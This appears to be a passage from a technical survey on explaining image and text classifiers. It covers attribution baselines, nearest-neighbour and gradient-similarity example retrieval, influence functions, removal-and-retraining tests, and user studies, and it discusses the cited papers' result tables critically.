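Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, a preprint, argue that many methods leave this baseline unclear. Some implicitly compare a layer's activations with zeros. But a black picture usually produces activations other than zero, because each layer also adds constants, and there may be no picture that would make the whole layer zero. Cui and Fan therefore choose a baseline picture $x'$ first and pass it through the network. The baseline at the layer is then $f_1(x')$, and the output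 to explain is

$$f_2\big(f_1(x)\big)-f_2\big(f_1(x')\big)$$

The original advice for integrated gradients was to choose a baseline with a score near zero. Cui and Fan reject this advice because networks can produce class scores and even locate objects in a black picture. They allow any picture as the baseline, as long as one interprets the result as a difference from that baseline.

They then check whether the contributions at different layers add up to the correct total. The table gives the average errors for a VGG network on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The method in the middle column uses a single gradient and an implicit baseline of zeros, while theirs averages gradients at 256 points along the path.

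| Stage of the network | Single gradient | 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.28 | 0.184 |
| Second | 8.11 | 0.103 |
| Third | 7.32 | 0.087 |
| Fourth | 5.97 | 0.078 |
| Fifth | 0.87 | 0.134 |

The errors mostly shrink towards the output, probably because the remaining part of the network is closer to linear and easier to approximate. But the error in the last column rises at the fifth stage, which Cui and Fan do not explain. They acknowledge that comparing the two methods' errors is not entirely fair, because the methods have different baselines.

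They conclude that one can attribute a decision to any layer with equally good results. In their view, early heatmaps look less meaningful only because the network has not finished extracting features yet. But this conclusion depends on using the total error as the measure of quality. In the example with the score $2a+3b$, assigning 2.5 to each pixel also gives the correct total of 5, although both contributions are wrong. A small error therefore shows that the calculation is numerically accurate, but it doesn't show that the calculation credits the right features.

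Cui and Fan also qualify the conclusion themselves. They recommend deep layers for showing the features the whole network bases its decision on, and they criticize another method for using features from too early a stage. So the choice of layer still matters, at least for this purpose.

Because their method allows any picture as a baseline, a retrieved training example could serve as one too. At the penultimate layer, this requires no approximation. If $h$ is the representation of the new input, $h'$ that of the training example and $w_j$ the final classifier's weights for class $j$, the difference between their logits is

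$$o_j(h)-o_j(h') = \sum_d w_{j,d}\,(h_d-h'_d)$$

Suppose the class's weights are (2, −1, 0), the new representation is (3, 1, 4) and the training example's is (1, 2, 9). The three units contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the score difference of 5. The third unit nevertheless accounts for 25 of the total squared distance of 30 between the two representations. A search by Euclidean distance could therefore reject this training example almost entirely because of a unit that has no effect on the class's score.

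## Whether the retrieved examples explain the decision

When a network labels a photograph "cat" and a search finds a similar training photograph of a cat, the pair can support three claims: that the network represents the two photographs similarly, that the example's label matches the prediction, and that the network made the prediction because the example was in its training data. Each claim needs its own test. There is good evidence of similar representation with some similarity measures, and of matching labels on most inputs, but much weaker evidence that the retrieved example caused the prediction.

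### Whether similarity depends on training

A search in a hidden layer always returns the closest examples there, but an untrained network might return almost the same ones. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked for this with a model randomization test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They ranked the training examples by similarity to a new input, first in the trained network and then in a copy with random weights. If the two rankings correlate strongly, the similarity measure reflects the data more than what the network has learned.

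They also tested whether the closest example would make sense to a user:

- In the identical class test, it must have the label that the network predicted.
- In the identical subclass test, they merge the classes at random into two groups, train a network to tell only the groups apart, and check whether the closest example comes from the same original class. If cats and trucks are in one group, a cat should still match a cat.

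The table gives average success rates for a selection of the measures, over six datasets of pictures, texts and tables.

| Similarity measure | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
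| Cosine, all hidden layers joined | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Joining all the layers failed the randomization test because, on some datasets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the random network's ranking. The early layers may be the cause, since similar pictures tend to produce similar activations there even without training.

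Only the cosine of gradients did well on all three tests. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change with each weight, so two examples are similar by this measure if they would push the weights in the same direction. For a linear classifier, the measure splits into two parts:

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. In the earlier example with the classes cat, chicken and dog, the network predicted chicken, and $r$ was (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Suppose the network gives a training example of a chicken probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so that $r'$ is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The first cosine is 0.98. For a training example of a dog with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same cosine is −0.32.

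The measure therefore uses the training labels directly, unlike distances in a hidden layer, and this makes the identical class test much easier to pass. The subclass test is fairer because those labels don't distinguish the subclasses, and the measure's lead over the joined layers is small on that test.

### Whether the neighbours share the predicted label

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, checked how often a network's output matched the label of the nearest training example. They used 1,000 test pictures from each of two datasets and found the nearest example by cosine similarity at several depths in the network.

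| Position in the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First position measured | 0.962 | 0.328 |
| Middle of the network | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| Just before the final fully connected layer | 0.997 | 0.877 |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.998 | 0.881 |

Agreement rises with depth on both datasets, so Yadav and Chaudhuri recommend the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the final fully connected layer raises agreement by only four pictures in 1,000. At that layer, about 12% of the pictures still have a nearest neighbour with a different label, so the explanation would be like saying that a picture shows a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog.

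Two very accurate classifiers must agree on most pictures, so the neighbours and the network can agree often without working alike. This could explain the agreement of 0.962 at the first position on MNIST, where the network has done very little processing. Agreement on the pictures that the network gets wrong would be more informative, but Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report it separately.

One way to guarantee that the neighbours agree with the decision is to base the decision on their labels. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the final step of several text classifiers with the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors vote. On one task, accuracy was 81.0% with the vote and 81.2% without it. They then deleted one word at a time and measured how much each deletion reduced the share of neighbours with the predicted label.

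In one test, "terribly" was inserted before a positive word in 66 favourable film reviews, as in "terribly impressive". When the words in each review were ranked from most to least negative, the average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 by neighbour support and 1.7 by the ordinary classifier's confidence, so neighbour support better reflected its meaning in context. Adversarial inputs can still make neighbour-based credibility misleading, as Papernot and McDaniel showed by attacking the first layer.

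### When all examples of a class are equally close

Label agreement is highest in the late layers, but tight classes in those layers can make the order of the neighbours arbitrary.

Suppose a one-dimensional layer places training sneakers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, with the sneaker class mean at 0. It places a new sneaker at 3 and an ankle boot at 10. A later layer moves the training sneakers 1,000 times closer to their mean and leaves the new sneaker and the ankle boot in place.

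| Training example | Distance at the earlier layer | Distance at the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaker A | 1 | 2.998 |
| Sneaker B | 3 | 3.000 |
| Sneaker C | 5 | 3.002 |
| Ankle boot | 7 | 7.000 |

C is five times as far from the new sneaker as A is at the earlier layer, but only about 0.1% farther at the later layer. If a second training run moved A 0.005 farther from the new sneaker at both layers, A would still be the closest of the three at the earlier layer, at a distance of 1.005, but the farthest at the later layer, at 3.003. The boot remains clearly farther away in every case.

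More generally, let $h$ be the new representation, $\mu$ the class mean and $\mu+\varepsilon d_i$ the representation of training example $i$. For small $\varepsilon$, the distance is approximately

$$\lVert h-\mu\rVert - \varepsilon\, \frac{d_i^\top (h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

Only the second term differs between examples, and it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The final classifier's scores for these examples also become nearly equal, so any of them would work equally well as a reference for the class.

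Real networks don't reach this limit. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until it converged. The representations appeared to have collapsed, but clustering them without labels still recovered the original ten classes, so the small remaining differences contained information about the pictures.

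This experiment recovered whole classes, which is easier than ranking individual pictures within a class. In the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer found the right subclass no more often than distance between raw inputs. The network in the clustering experiment also didn't need the differences within a class to give the right coarse label.

An earlier layer may give a more meaningful order, but its nearest neighbours match the network's output less often. On CIFAR-10, the label of the nearest neighbour in the middle of the network matched the output for only 76% of pictures.

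### Removing the neighbours and retraining

If an example caused a prediction, a network trained without it should behave differently. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested this on 500 pictures from each dataset. For each picture, they removed its nearest neighbours at the last layer from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the predicted label changed.

| Neighbours removed | Labels changed, MNIST | Labels changed, CIFAR-10 |
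|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, removing one of the 50,000 training pictures appears to change a fifth of the predictions, but removing 20 has no greater effect. Retraining itself is the more likely cause, because a network can classify difficult pictures differently each time it is trained. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report a control in which they retrained the network after removing nothing, or after removing random examples.

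The losses support the same conclusion. Removing supporting examples should raise the loss on the new picture, but on CIFAR-10 the average loss fell in every row, and the loss rose for only about 30% to 33% of the pictures. The experiment therefore can't show that the neighbours caused the predictions, but it doesn't rule this out, because other training pictures may contain the same information, as Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest.

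In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) removed many more examples and judged the effect on an average training run, which reduces the influence of chance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they looked for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal made a ResNet-9 misclassify it. They removed the training pictures most similar to the test picture first, up to 1,280, or about a quarter of the pictures in a class.

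They compared this with two methods that estimate each training example's effect on the output. Datamodels trains thousands of networks on random halves of the data and fits a linear function that predicts a network's output from which examples it was trained on. TRAK approximates these effects using gradients from far fewer networks.

| Method | Networks used for the ranking | Misclassified after removing fewer than 500 | Misclassified after removing up to 1,280 |
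|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |

Datamodels did better than similarity when it used 300,000 networks. Similarity came closer when Singla and colleagues changed the labels of the top-ranked examples to the network's second choice instead of removing the examples. Changing fewer than 30 labels was then enough to cause an error on 47% of the test pictures, compared with 50% for Datamodels with 300,000 networks. But training a network on wrong labels is a stronger intervention than removing examples.

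These results support the idea that similar training pictures affect a prediction, but they give less support to searching for those pictures in the classifier's own layers. The similarity ranking came from a separate network trained on the pictures without labels. Rankings from a classifier's own features were worse at finding pictures whose removal affected the prediction. The classifier's tightly packed classes could be one reason, since training without labels does not specifically group all pictures of cats together.

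Such a ranking would fail the randomization test because it doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. Yet it predicts the effect of removing data better than the classifier's own hidden layer does. It also carried over to a different architecture, MobileNetV2, where it beat TRAK with 100 networks. Dependence on the trained network and causal relevance are therefore separate properties.

### Estimating influence instead of similarity

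Influence functions try to estimate cause directly. The influence of training example $i$ on a new input $z$ is the change in loss that would follow from leaving the example out:

$$\ell(z;\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ are the trained weights and $\theta_{-i}$ the weights after training without example $i$. Retraining once for every example would take too long, so the method approximates the change from the gradients of the two examples and the curvature of the loss.

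Influence functions often retrieve examples that look strange. Hanawa and colleagues trace this to training examples with very large gradients. Influence functions multiply the similarity in direction by the length of the gradient, so an example with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 1 scores 0.9, while an outlier with a similarity of 0.1 and a length of 20 scores 2. The same few outliers then rank first for many different inputs. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring length.

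A retrieved example from another class isn't necessarily wrong, because it can affect the decision by shifting the boundary between the classes. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the class and subclass tests with two others in *DualView*. In one, they gave some training examples wrong labels and checked how early these examples appeared in each method's ranking. In the other, they added the same mark to some training pictures of one class and to test pictures of other classes. When the mark made the network choose the first class, the top-ranked training example should have had the mark too.

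| Test | Dataset | Gradient similarity | Influence functions | DualView | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical class | MNIST | 0.979 | 0.107 | 0.979 | 0.100 |
| Identical class | CIFAR-10 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| Identical subclass | MNIST | 0.975 | 0.096 | 0.663 | 0.100 |
| Identical subclass | CIFAR-10 | 0.841 | 0.480 | 0.486 | 0.100 |
| Wrong labels | MNIST | 0.030 | 0.991 | 0.709 | 0.500 |
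| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.276 | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| Marked pictures | MNIST | 0.977 | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.030 |
| Marked pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.430 | 0.030 |

Influence functions are good at finding wrong labels because they give more weight to examples with a high loss. Gradient similarity did far better in the test with marked pictures, which is the closest to a test of cause because the researchers had created the cause themselves. However, only 72 pictures were usable for this test on CIFAR-10, and Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence for only the last layer to save time.

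DualView replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of training representations. Each class score is then exactly a sum of contributions from individual training examples. This sum completely explains the new last layer, though not the one it replaced.

In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) apply a similar idea to every layer. They save each change in the weights during training and calculate how much it contributes to the layer's response to a new input. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the contributions in later layers came more clearly from particular classes. To make the method practical, they had to train on batches drawn from one class at a time, so it can't explain a network already trained in the usual way.

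A more basic problem with leaving out one example at a time is that it can miss the influence of examples that duplicate each other. Suppose two nearly identical photographs of a rare bird are the only reason a network recognizes the species. Removing either has no effect because the other remains, so both get an influence of zero, although removing both would change the prediction. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) try to capture such joint effects by gradually changing the whole training set into a baseline dataset and adding up each example's influence along the way.

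Newer removal tests also distinguish training examples that help cause a decision from those that merely share its label. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) lets methods remove training examples only from the new input's own class, as Singla and colleagues did. A method therefore can't do well just by finding the right class. It has to rank the examples within that class by their effect on the decision, and tight clusters make that ranking unreliable.

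Much of the recent work on this question concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures, and the evidence there on similarity is mixed. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) removed the 1,000 training pictures that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated the picture again. On two datasets, the new picture's similarity to the original fell to 0.92 and 0.94 with a method that doesn't use the model's gradients, and to 0.91 and 0.93 with a gradient-based one.

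*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that rankings by visual similarity did relatively poorly in removal tests, although their top results looked convincing. For a generated car, all but one of the methods returned mostly cars, and the exception also returned boats, aircraft and a dog. *GUDA* (2026) found that similarity could compete with other methods at ranking groups of training data but was usually worse at identifying the most important group.

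Similarity searches are much faster than influence estimates. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adjusts a representation so that distances within it predict influence estimates, which allows a search for influential pictures in tens of milliseconds. A classifier's hidden layer has not been adjusted in this way.

### What people make of the examples

People may misread why the network treats two examples as similar. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A viewer might assume that the network is using their colour when it is actually using their shape.

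*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) addresses this by drawing a box around the matching regions. One version of the method finds the region of the new picture that matters most to its classification. It then searches the 50 nearest training examples for the region with the most similar activations, considering only regions that were also important to those examples' classifications.

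To test whether such regions matter, researchers covered them in the training pictures and trained the network further. With another version of the method, accuracy on bird species fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, with 65.7% accuracy compared with 68.4% for random regions.

They then showed 163 people 24 ImageNet pictures that a network had misclassified and, as attention checks, 8 that it had classified correctly. Each picture came with its nearest training example, and half of the misclassified ones also had boxes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the network's label was correct.

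The boxes had no consistent effect. Kenny and colleagues report a significant difference between the two sets of pictures when both had boxes (1.93 against 1.77), but the sets contained different pictures, and one set received higher ratings in general. In a later analysis of four ambiguous pictures, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, and the researchers chose these pictures after seeing the ratings.

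One of the ambiguous pictures showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had classified as "lemon". The box showed that the network was responding to the fruit, which could reasonably make the answer seem less wrong. For a less ambiguous mistake, the same effect would be harmful, because people would be more willing to accept an error.

Every participant saw training examples, so the study can't show whether examples are better than no explanation. It also didn't test whether people could predict what the network would do next. Earlier evidence on highlighted examples is even weaker. Of two previous studies that Kenny and colleagues discuss, one had ten participants and no control group, and the other didn't report how many people took part. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but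 an example can be convincing even if it had no effect on the decision.
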